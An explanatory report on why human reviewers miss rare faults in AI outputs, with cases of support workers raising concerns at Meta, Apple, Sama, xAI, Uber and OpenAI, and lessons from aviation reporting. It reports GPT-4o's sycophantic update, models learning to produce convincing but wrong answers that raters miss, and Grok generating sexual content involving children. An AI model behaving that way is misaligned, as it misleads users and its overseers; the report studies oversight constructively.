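People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 specialists at an American hospital. They added them gradually enough that only about 1 per cent of all the cases had cancer. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing they were in a study.

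The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in their daily work, but 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session where half the cases had cancer. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The two settings also differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

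When targets are rare, people seem more reluctant to report them but no worse at telling them from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there", with no clear change in the ability to distinguish targets from non-targets. Professionals were not reliably less affected than novices. The true shift may be smaller than the reported average, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.

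Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. The two explanations are hard to separate, because people who aren't paying attention also report fewer targets, whether or not one is present.

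The remedy depends on why raters miss faults. If they hesitate over answers that look slightly wrong, a company could tell them to flag anything doubtful. If their attention wanders, they need shorter sessions or more varied work.

Few of these experiments used targets as rare as a serious AI fault might be. In most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, between 2 and 5 per cent of the items were targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and players risk nothing by missing one.

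### Why flags get ignored

Rarity also makes a reviewer's flags less reliable. Suppose that one AI output in 1,000 is faulty, and that a reviewer flags 70 per cent of the faulty outputs and 2 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, the reviewer would flag 70 of the 100 faulty ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 70 of the 2,068 flags, or about 3 per cent, would be correct.

The reviewer is right about nearly 98 per cent of all outputs, but an engineer who investigated 30 of these flags would find only about one fault and could easily conclude that the reviewer was no good. At ten minutes a flag, checking them all would take 345 hours, or about five hours for each real fault. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a fault that could kill someone, but too much for a wrong date in a history essay.

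The table shows the results for the same 100,000 outputs under other arrangements. The more reluctant and more willing reviewers tell faulty outputs from good ones exactly as well as the original reviewer, and differ only in how sure they need to be before they flag something.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | Faults caught | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviewer | 70 | 1,998 | 3% |
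| More reluctant reviewer | 50 | 500 | 9% |
| More willing reviewer | 90 | About 9,700 | 1% |
| Second reviewer must agree | 49 | 40 | 55% |
| Software picks 1,000 outputs for the reviewer | 56 | 18 | 75% |

A company that penalises false alarms will probably get the more reluctant reviewer, whose flags are more believable but who misses 20 more faults. Getting a second opinion on each flag also lets about 20 more faults through, but makes the remaining flags far more convincing, provided the two reviewers judge independently.

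The last row assumes that the 1,000 outputs the software flags as suspicious include 80 of the 100 faulty ones. About one in every 12 or 13 outputs the reviewer sees is therefore faulty, which should also reduce the effect of rarity. But the reviewer never sees the other 20 faults, and remote assistance has the same weakness. The 2 per cent rate of false alarms is optimistic here, since correct outputs that the software flags may also look suspicious to people.

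A group of flags can be informative even when each flag is unreliable. If all 1,000 answers about a certain drug are correct, the reviewer will wrongly flag about 20 of them. If an update makes 5 per cent of those answers faulty, the reviewer will flag about 54. Chance alone would almost never produce that many, so an engineer who counted flags by topic could see that something had changed before reading any of the flagged answers.

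### Planting known faults

Airports in many countries insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tell screeners when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 102 students searched displays of Ls for a T, which appeared in 10 per cent of them. The students found more of these real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, at least half of which contained a T. False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent.

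The benefit was narrow, because when people searched for both a T and an O, it depended on how often each letter had appeared among the planted targets. Eye tracking suggested that the planted letters drew people's eyes towards similar shapes rather than making them search more thoroughly. Planting invented legal citations in a rater's queue might therefore help the rater find other invented citations, but it may do little for kinds of fault that nobody at the company has thought of. Planting them would also show the company how many known faults its raters miss, a measurement that Margondai and colleagues recommend.

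Other attempts to help people notice rare targets have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list several, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the picture they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that an earlier team tried. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

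Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every item whether they were right made them even more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because they were usually told they had been right to report nothing. Hearing about a fault that somebody found or missed may have the opposite effect, since it reminds people that faults exist.

### Checking AI that is usually right

Better AI makes faults rarer, so reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them, but the total number they miss can still fall. If faults fell from one output in 20 to one in 1,000, and the share missed rose from 12 to 30 per cent, the number missed would fall from 6 to 0.3 per 1,000 outputs. Better AI could increase the danger, however, if the most serious faults stayed as common while trivial ones became rarer, because reviewers used to finding nothing would probably miss more of the serious ones.

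People may also make less effort when they expect the AI to be right. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. In a 2025 survey of 319 office and professional workers, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey relied on self-reports, and thinking less hard may be sensible when the AI does the task well.

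Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, show mathematically why a worker who is neither lazy nor mistaken might stop checking. In a simplified version of their model, the worker gains 8 points if a task goes right and loses 6 if it goes wrong. A worker who finds an error redoes the task, which costs 2.5 points of effort and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Finding an error is therefore worth

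14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 points

If a thorough check costs 1 point and always finds the error, and finding an error is worth 8 points, checking is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than one time in eight. The worker therefore checks when the error rate is 35 per cent, since a check earns 2.8 points on average before subtracting its cost, but not when the rate is 5 per cent and the average is 0.4.

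The company loses more from a failure than the worker does, so under Huang and colleagues' values the same check is worth making for the company whenever the AI is wrong more than about 1.6 per cent of the time. When the error rate is between 1.6 and 12.5 per cent, the check is worth making for the company but not for the worker. A rater on piece rates may have even less reason to check, because the rater loses nothing by missing a fault unless somebody finds it later.

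Time limits widen this gap by discouraging checks, especially among raters who lose pay when they run over. The laboratory evidence on speed is mixed. In vigilance experiments, people detect fewer signals when items arrive faster. Caruso and colleagues found no clear sign that deadlines made the effect of rarity worse, but they note that experiments with strict deadlines often use simpler pictures.

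### Following the AI's suggestion

A wrong suggestion from an AI can mislead people who would otherwise have answered correctly. In a 2023 experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe, radiologists judged mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent when the advice was right and between 20 and 45 per cent when it was wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. An annotator who sees the software's label before choosing one may be influenced in the same way. Asking for the annotator's own answer first would avoid this, but it would take longer and lose some of the savings from using the software.

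People can also trust AI too little. In one experiment, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had it must have made little use of much of its ability.

The largest analysis in the review pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when the person was better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. These averages are a poor guide to today's systems, because results varied enormously and most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate current language models. The general pattern is still worrying for raters, because models now outperform non-specialists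 on many of the questions raters judge.

Another problem arises when raters use AI themselves. At GlobalLogic, a rater who asked Gemini about one of its own answers could get the same error back. Using a different model would help only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Agreement between raters would also mean less, because raters who ask the same chatbot are not judging independently.

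Models trained on human approval may also start making mistakes that raters find harder to see, because the training rewards convincing answers whether or not they are correct. One possible remedy is to have two models argue opposite sides, with a human or a weaker model as judge. In one experiment, this raised the judges' accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent when the debaters had information the judges lacked. In other settings, the gains were smaller or disappeared.

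### What people can add

People are most useful as checkers when they have knowledge the system lacks. A Malay speaker may recognise a local insult that a model has translated as a compliment, and the operators who follow delivery robots round Seoul learn the routes. Specialist raters, moderators who work in their own dialect and technicians who handle the machine can have this advantage, but general labellers rarely do. A remote agent working from a shared pool may be answering a question about a city they have never visited.

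Automatic checks usually look for faults that somebody has already described, whereas a person may notice one that nobody has described. Detailed instructions can discourage this. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow procedures and then rely on their intelligence when no procedure applies. Since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies and giving people practice at solving problems. Labellers whose guidelines cover every case get little of this teaching or practice.

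Red teamers have better conditions for finding new kinds of fault. They choose what to try and meet faults often because they provoke them, so rarity should affect them less. But they find only the faults they think of provoking, and a user with an odd request or a rater reading ordinary conversations may come across one that no tester imagined. Repair technicians also get regular practice at diagnosis, at least until the machines become very reliable.

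Even an alert worker needs a way to report observations that the form doesn't cover. A rater who can only choose between two answers can't report that both contain the same invented source, and the agent who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was replying to a yes-or-no question. Aurora's employees can submit safety concerns in their own words, but platform workers paid by the task may not be paid for the time it takes to do this.

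Comments would include plenty of false alarms too, but engineers can check them much faster than flags alone. If a rater writes that an answer relies on a repealed tax rule, an engineer can look up the rule in a minute. With only a flag, the engineer has to read the whole answer and guess what the rater saw.

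## Cases in which support workers raised concerns

A rater's comment is useful only if somebody acts on it, and companies rarely publish what happens to these comments. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from workers who went to journalists or from inquiries after something had gone wrong. In the largest recent case, Kenyan annotators described private footage from Meta's smart glasses, and their employer lost the contract within two months.

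### What the glasses recorded

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and microphones, and wearers can ask an AI assistant about what they are looking at. Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. To help train the assistant, annotators at the outsourcer Sama in Nairobi labelled images and videos from the glasses.

The Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published the annotators' accounts on 27 February 2026, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) describes a nervous worker talking to the reporters at a hotel in Nairobi. The annotators had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, as well as bank details. *Meta promised it wouldn’t spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) describes a case in which a pair of the glasses left on a bedside table filmed the wearer's partner, who had never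 agreed to it.

The annotators needed no technical skill to see that something was wrong. One thought that the wearers couldn't know, "because if they knew they wouldn't be recording". But according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*, annotators had no way to flag footage that seemed to have been recorded without consent, and Sama's contracts typically included non-disclosure agreements. PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026) reports that some also felt unable to refuse the work.

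The workers also had a lot to lose. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar of 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's training in Nairobi. Those who got both the training and a referral to a Sama job earned 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training earned no more than the comparison group after two and a half years. A job at Sama was therefore probably better than what most applicants would otherwise have found.

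### A company wrong, a system fault or both

Meta allegedly misled people about who would see their footage. It promised wearers control over what they shared. But The Decoder reports that the assistant automatically processes speech, images and sometimes video, that Meta can share this data with third parties, and that users can't turn the processing off. Meta says it discloses the use of contractors in its privacy policy. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that Meta's legal liability was unclear, partly because its terms allow review to be "automated or manual".

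Some of the images may also have come from system faults. UploadVR points out that the glasses can falsely detect "Hey Meta" and take a picture nobody asked for. Meta says it filters the data to protect privacy before contractors see it, but some annotators reported seeing identifiable faces. If the filter usually works but misses some faces, that is also a system fault.

An annotator looking at a picture of a bathroom can't tell whether the wearer asked a question or the glasses wrongly detected one. Meta presumably could, if it kept a record of what triggered each recording. A button that let annotators flag "this person may not know" would therefore have helped Meta find technical faults as well as protect people's privacy.

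### Three accounts of the lost contract

On 16 April, 48 days after the Swedish investigation appeared, Sama announced that 1,108 employees in Nairobi would lose their jobs. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Sama had received formal notice from Meta ending a "major engagement". According to The Next Web, the workers got six days' notice.

Meta said it ended the contract because Sama "don't meet our standards". It did not say which standards Sama had missed or when it had decided this.

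Sama denies this and says Meta never told it of any failure. It also says it tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Naftali Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, alleges that Meta was punishing the workers for speaking out. Wambalo calls the standards Meta was enforcing "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that allegation.

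The publicity probably had something to do with the decision. Meta had used Sama for data labelling since 2017, according to Vota. If the work were going to end at a random moment in those nine years, the chance of it ending in the 48 days after the investigation would be about 1.5 per cent.

That doesn't show that Meta wanted to punish anyone. It may have wanted to distance itself from an embarrassing supplier, or the story may have prompted a review that found real failings. Meta's account and Wambalo's could also describe the same decision. If the standards included confidentiality, Meta could regard the interviews as a breach of contract, while the workers would experience the result as punishment for telling the truth.

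All three have an interest in having their own version believed. Meta is defending itself in court, Sama needed other clients to trust its work, and Wambalo's movement campaigns for data workers. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers, reports that 35 workers affiliated with the movement have gone to court over a draft Kenyan business law that they see as endorsing exploitation. A review of Sama dated before 27 February would strongly support Meta's account, while internal messages linking the decision to the interviews would support Wambalo's.

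Sama's workers had made similar allegations before. Daniel Motaung led an attempt to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators in 2019 and lost his job. Vota cites TIME's report that the dismissal letter accused him of putting Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. In 2023 Meta's moderation work in Nairobi moved to another outsourcer, Majorel. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, 43 moderators then sued, alleging that the change was meant to punish them for organising and that Majorel had told its recruiters to avoid people from Sama. Even if these claims are wrong, they gave annotators good reason to expect trouble for speaking up.

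Most of the 1,108 people who received redundancy notices in 2026 had presumably never spoken to the Swedish reporters. Someone willing to risk their own job may be less willing to risk the jobs of a thousand colleagues, and those colleagues have a reason to discourage them from speaking out.

### Regulators, courts and liquidation

Regulators moved quickly at first. In early March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to Meta to ask how it handled the footage. The office said that smart glasses should "put users in control", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation. Italy's regulator had sent Meta questions about the glasses before the story broke. None of these steps settled whether Meta had broken the law.

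In the United States, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed a class action on 4 March against Meta and the glasses maker Luxottica of America. They allege that the companies broke federal and state laws by not disclosing that videos went to a Kenyan subcontractor. Hong (2026) reports in *‘Feeding the beast’* that an amended complaint on 31 August added bystanders, who never bought the glasses and had no chance to read the privacy policy. Meta denies the allegations, which were still unproven in September.

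Meta's spokesperson told Hong that the company "may review that data" when people use the assistant, so human review has apparently continued without Sama. The disclosure informed the public and led to inquiries, but there is little sign that it stopped the practice the annotators objected to.

Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported on 9 November that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. When Sama announced the layoffs in April, former Facebook moderators were still seeking $1.6 billion in a separate case over their pay and mental health support. A company in liquidation may be unable to pay much, so more now depends on whether the courts hold Meta responsible for people it never formally employed. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights organisation, responded by calling for compensation for data workers, investigations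 of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

### The Siri recordings

Apple responded very differently to a similar disclosure. In July 2019 a contractor who graded recordings from Siri, Apple's voice assistant, went to the Guardian. Hern (2019) reported in *Apple contractors 'regularly hear confidential details' on Siri recordings* that the graders heard medical consultations, drug deals and people having sex. Many of the recordings were accidental, because Siri could mistake a sound such as a zip for its wake phrase.

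Graders could report an accidental recording to Apple as a technical problem, but the contractor knew of no procedure for reporting its content. If Siri recorded a patient talking to a doctor, for example, a grader could report that Siri had activated by mistake, but had no known way to raise the concern that Apple might be wronging the patient by letting a stranger hear about their symptoms.

Apple said it used less than 1 per cent of daily Siri activations for grading and that the clips were usually only a few seconds long, but it suspended the programme worldwide about a week after the story. At the end of August it apologised, said it would stop keeping recordings unless users opted in, and promised that only its own employees would listen to them.

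The contractor's disclosure therefore changed what happened to users' data. It also led to more than 300 contractors in Cork, Ireland, losing their jobs, according to the Guardian. Thomas Le Bonniec, a former contractor there who had helped expose the programme, went public in 2020 because he thought European regulators had done too little. At the end of 2024 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle an American lawsuit over accidental recordings, without admitting wrongdoing.

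Apple may have found it easier than Meta to give way because it marketed itself on privacy and Siri could keep answering questions with far fewer recordings. Meta is still teaching its assistant to understand whatever people look at, so it has more reason to keep collecting footage.

### Illegal images at Sama and xAI

Concerns raised internally do seem to have stopped a project at Sama in 2022. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023) describes how Sama labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and then began a pilot project to collect images. Some of the images were illegal under American law, including some that Sama had categorised as child sexual abuse. Sama said that its East African team raised concerns with executives right away, and that the company then ended the pilot and cancelled all its remaining work for OpenAI.

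Workers could see possible wrongdoing by a company in the material itself, and the executives they told had the power to stop the work. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had not looked at the ones it received.

The reason for the cancellation is less certain than Sama's statement suggests. Four employees told TIME that the company had given them a different reason, TIME's critical coverage of Sama's work for Facebook. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company has more reason to listen to an internal warning when it is getting bad publicity. Sama also didn't specify whether labellers or their managers had given the warning.

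Either way, the decision left most of the roughly three dozen people on the OpenAI projects with lower-paid work and the others without jobs. A worker who had watched this happen might hesitate to report the next illegal image, even though the first report had succeeded.

Workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a more routine way to report such material. Grace Kay reported for Business Insider in September 2025 that 12 of more than 30 current and former workers had come across sexually explicit material while training the company's chatbot, Grok. The material included users' requests for sexual content involving children. Some workers said Grok had produced such content, which is a system fault.

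The workers could press a button to flag illegal content, so that xAI could quarantine it and keep Grok from learning from it. The company later told them to alert a manager as well. Flagging can keep a bad example out of the training data without anyone finding out why the model complied with the request. In January 2026, Grok caused an international scandal by making sexualised pictures of women, and in some cases children, for users of the social network X. Much of this concerned edits to photographs of real people, so it may have involved a different weakness from the one the workers had seen.

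The users who had asked for these outputs saw them before xAI's workers did, but had no reason to complain. Support workers can be the first people who both see a fault and want it fixed.

### Google's raters

The best-known dispute at GlobalLogic, the outsourcing company whose raters judged Gemini's answers, was about how workers were treated. Bansal (2025), in Wired's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*, reported that more than 200 contractors had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts. Raters had been organising over pay and job security, and some had discussed their wages in the company's online social spaces before GlobalLogic restricted the use of those spaces.

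Two workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American law on workers' right to organise. One said they were dismissed after asking about pay transparency, and the other said they were dismissed after speaking up for colleagues. Andrew Lauzon, one of the raters who lost their jobs, said the company's only explanation was a "ramp-down" of the project. Google responded, as it did to other complaints there, that it was not the employer.

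Bansal also saw documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using the raters to train a system to rate answers automatically, which is another possible reason for the cuts. Large layoffs are weak evidence of retaliation on their own, since most of the people laid off may never have complained.

Comparing job losses among outspoken and quiet workers would be more informative. Suppose 20 of an outsourcer's raters had spoken up, and the company then cut 10 per cent of all its raters. If it chose them at random, about two of the 20 would be expected to lose their jobs. If ten did, chance would be very unlikely to explain it, although the company might still argue that those ten worked on a project that was closing.

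Some of the problems the raters complained about also affected the quality of Gemini. Raters who had to judge specialised answers under time pressure could see that they were likely to miss mistakes. They could identify this weakness in the checking process without finding a particular fault in the model, and a company could act on such a warning before any bad answer reached the public.

### Uber's test cars

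Robbie Miller, a manager in the operations group for Uber's self-driving tests, emailed a warning to executives and lawyers on 13 March 2018. The tests depended on people in the driver's seat to take over when the software failed. *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (Efrati, 2018) reports that Miller's email said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, and that some of the drivers did not seem to be properly vetted or trained. Miller wanted a much smaller test fleet and a return to two people in each car.

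Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, who was alone in the car, had been looking at a phone. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors.

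Miller wrote in the email that the cars hit things too often and that the people meant to catch their mistakes were not good enough, but had not identified the particular flaw in the software that failed to recognise Herzberg. A manager could see the broader pattern in reports from the whole fleet, whereas each driver knew mainly about their own shifts.

Uber did not suspend testing in the five days after the email. It did so after Herzberg's death, and when it put cars back on public roads in December 2018, it had two people in each. Pausing a programme takes a large company much less time than redesigning one, which would be hard to do in five days. Miller had sent the email directly to people with the authority to pause testing.

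### The ChatGPT update

OpenAI's testers came closest to catching a fault in an AI model before release. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

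In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before the release. Their main worry was a change in its tone and style. The results of automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. OpenAI released the new version, and later called that the wrong decision.

The testers reported a symptom without clearly recognising the fault behind it. A report that a model seems "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a chart showing that users prefer the new version. A few transcripts might have been more persuasive. For example, a tester could have told both the old and the new model about a plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine and shown that only the new one praised the idea.

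None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was part of the cause, because people often like agreeable answers. Ordinary raters who judge one reply at a time might have liked them too. The expert testers had the advantage of talking to the model at length and knowing how earlier versions behaved.

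Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its test results were good, and that it would give more weight to hands-on testing. The warning led to these stated changes only after the public had independently found the fault.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | What workers noticed | Type of problem | Whom they told | What followed |
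|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's glasses, 2026 | Intimate footage | Alleged company wrong, perhaps with system faults | Journalists | Inquiries, a lawsuit and 1,108 redundancy notices |
| Siri, 2019 | Private recordings | Alleged company wrong and a system fault | A journalist | Apple made human review opt-in, and contractors lost work |
| Sama and OpenAI, 2022 | Illegal images | Possible company wrong | Sama's executives | Sama ended the work, and labellers lost pay or jobs |
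| xAI, 2025 | Sexual content involving children | System fault where Grok produced it | The company, through a flagging button | Quarantine of flagged items; wider effect unclear |
| GlobalLogic, 2025 | Poor pay and conditions | Alleged company wrong | Managers, colleagues and journalists | Layoffs and two labour complaints |
| Uber, 2018 | Frequent collisions and poorly trained drivers | Both | Executives and lawyers | No pause before a fatal crash |
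| ChatGPT, 2025 | A change in the model's manner | System fault | OpenAI, before release | Release, then withdrawal |

The two clearest successes, at Apple and at Sama in 2022, both concerned material that almost anyone would recognise as a problem. One person with a single recording or image had enough evidence. The public could force a change at Apple, and executives could stop the work at Sama. In both cases, some of the workers who had done the job ended up worse off.

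The system faults were harder to act on. The people who noticed warning signs before the public did were a manager at Uber with access to fleet records and expert testers at OpenAI who knew earlier versions of the model. Their warnings did not prevent the harm. The xAI workers easily recognised individual bad outputs, but there is no public evidence that their flags led to a lasting repair.

None of the seven cases shows an ordinary annotator or rater discovering a system fault before anyone else and getting it fixed. The closest case is the accidental recording problem at Apple, which graders could report, but Apple already knew about the problem and had a category for it.

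### Cases that leave no public record

The seven known cases are far from a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often workers succeed. An annotator who notices something odd and keeps quiet leaves no record. When an annotator's report leads an engineer to fix the problem the same afternoon, the only record, if any, is in a private list of bugs.

The number of public scandals can stay almost the same even when internal reporting becomes much less effective. Suppose that support workers notice 1,000 serious problems in a year and report 200 of them internally, and that companies fix 100 of those. Of the 900 problems left unfixed, ten reach a journalist. The public then hears only about failures, even though half of the internal reports succeeded. If companies had fixed only ten problems instead of 100, and the same proportion of the rest had reached a journalist, the public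 would have heard of 11 cases instead of ten.

Public cases also over-represent wrongdoing by companies compared with faults in AI systems. A journalist can explain in one sentence why strangers shouldn't watch people undress, but it is harder to write a story about a model that gives slightly worse medical answers after an update. Support workers probably find system faults more often than the public cases suggest, though most of these may be small faults that the developer expected them to find.

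Warnings that come before a disaster, by contrast, are more likely to become public, because investigators and reporters look for them. Miller's email became public after a death, and OpenAI described its testers' doubts about an update after an embarrassing withdrawal. If the testers also thought that half of the updates that turned out to be fine felt slightly off, OpenAI could have learned very little from their doubts about this one. To know how well such warnings predict trouble, a company would have to record testers' doubts about every update.

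## What decides whether a concern is reported and acted on

Even a company's private records are incomplete, because many people who notice a problem at work never report it. Researchers have studied this underreporting mostly in hospitals, on building sites and in other dangerous workplaces. American aviation has found a way to reduce it, but annotators and remote agents work under very different conditions from pilots, and few laws protect them if they speak up.

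### Why people keep quiet

For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), reviewers for the inspector general of the US health department searched patients' records for cases in which treatment had caused harm, then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them. Every hospital had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 14 per cent of the cases. In 62 per cent of cases, staff hadn't thought the event was something to report. In the remaining quarter, staff usually reported that kind of event but hadn't this time.

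Not recognising a reportable event therefore seems to have mattered more than fear in those hospitals. A rater may likewise see a kind of bad answer that the guidelines don't list, dislike it and not realise that anyone would want to know.

Management also affects whether injuries are reported. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008), in *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, compared the official injury logs of 38 construction firms with medical claims. Firms where workers thought managers cared little about safety left out 81 per cent of the injuries they should have logged, compared with 47 per cent at firms with a better safety climate. In *Accident Under-Reporting among Employees* (2010), Probst and Estrada surveyed 425 people in five hazardous industries and found 2.48 unreported accidents for every reported one.

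Workers with insecure jobs seem less likely to report problems. *The Relationship between Job Insecurity and Accident Under-Reporting* (Probst, Barbaranelli and Petitta, 2013), a survey of employees in the United States and Italy, linked insecurity to under-reporting in both countries. Surveys like this can't prove that insecurity is the cause, since insecure jobs may also have worse managers. But it is a plausible cause, and most of the African moderators who described problems at work also mentioned fear of reprisal.

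Subcontracted workers can lose a job without anyone formally dismissing them. On North Sea oil rigs, an operator could mark a contractor's worker "not required back", and the worker would not get another trip. Collinson (1999), in *Surviving the Rigs*, found that offshore workers hid accidents and near misses because they thought reports would hurt their appraisals, pay or job security. Quinlan, Mayhew and Bohle (2001) reviewed 93 studies and found that 76 linked precarious work to worse health or safety. If precarious workers also report less, official records will understate how much worse their health and safety are.

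People stay silent about other problems for more ordinary reasons. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent had at some point kept an important concern from their boss. Thirty per cent said they stayed silent because they feared others would think badly of them, 25 per cent because they thought speaking up would be useless, and 22.5 per cent because they feared punishment. The sample is small, but it suggests that a ban on retaliation would remove only some of the reasons for silence.

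### How aviation gets reports

Raters at one outsourcer have no way to warn those at another about a fault in the model they both work on. Airlines had a similar gap in 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. About six weeks after the near miss, on 1 December, a TWA airliner on the same approach hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

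The crash helped bring about the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration began collecting reports itself in 1975, but pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over in 1976 because it had no power to punish them. Its analysts can phone a reporter for details before removing all identifying information. They also return the part of the form with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing.

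That proof can protect the pilot from a penalty. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it within ten days. If the FAA finds out in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they have had no other violation in the past five years. This limited immunity doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

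NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see that someone reads them. The system has received more than two million reports, but that total doesn't show which feature matters most, because the system offers pilots all its features together.

A high number of reports may reflect workers' willingness to speak up rather than a dangerous workplace. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because nurses there felt freer to discuss mistakes. An AI company that ranked its outsourcers by how few problems they reported could reward the one whose workers were most afraid to report them.

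### How support work compares

| | Aviation | Annotation | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names | Comments usually come from an identifiable account | Managers may record agents' screens |
| Protection after a mistake | Limited immunity | A platform can suspend the account | Waymo withdraws certification until the agent retrains |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which can't punish | The platform or outsourcer | The operator or its contractor |
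| Feedback | Newsletter and alerts | Often none, or an automated reply | Aurora tracks each concern until it is resolved |

Non-disclosure agreements usually let raters report a fault to the outsourcer, but they stop raters from discussing problems with people on other projects and can leave them unsure whom they may tell. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets people confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about suspected law-breaking without being liable for revealing a trade secret. But raters who don't know about the law may still stay silent for fear of breaking the agreement.

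Workers on piece rates lose money each time they report a concern. In *Pressure to Produce = Pressure to Reduce Accident Reporting?* (2013), Probst and Graso found that copper miners under more pressure to produce had more negative attitudes to reporting accidents. Pilots aren't paid for their reports either, but reporting gives their licences some protection. A rater who admits to approving 40 faulty answers gets nothing in return and may lose their account.

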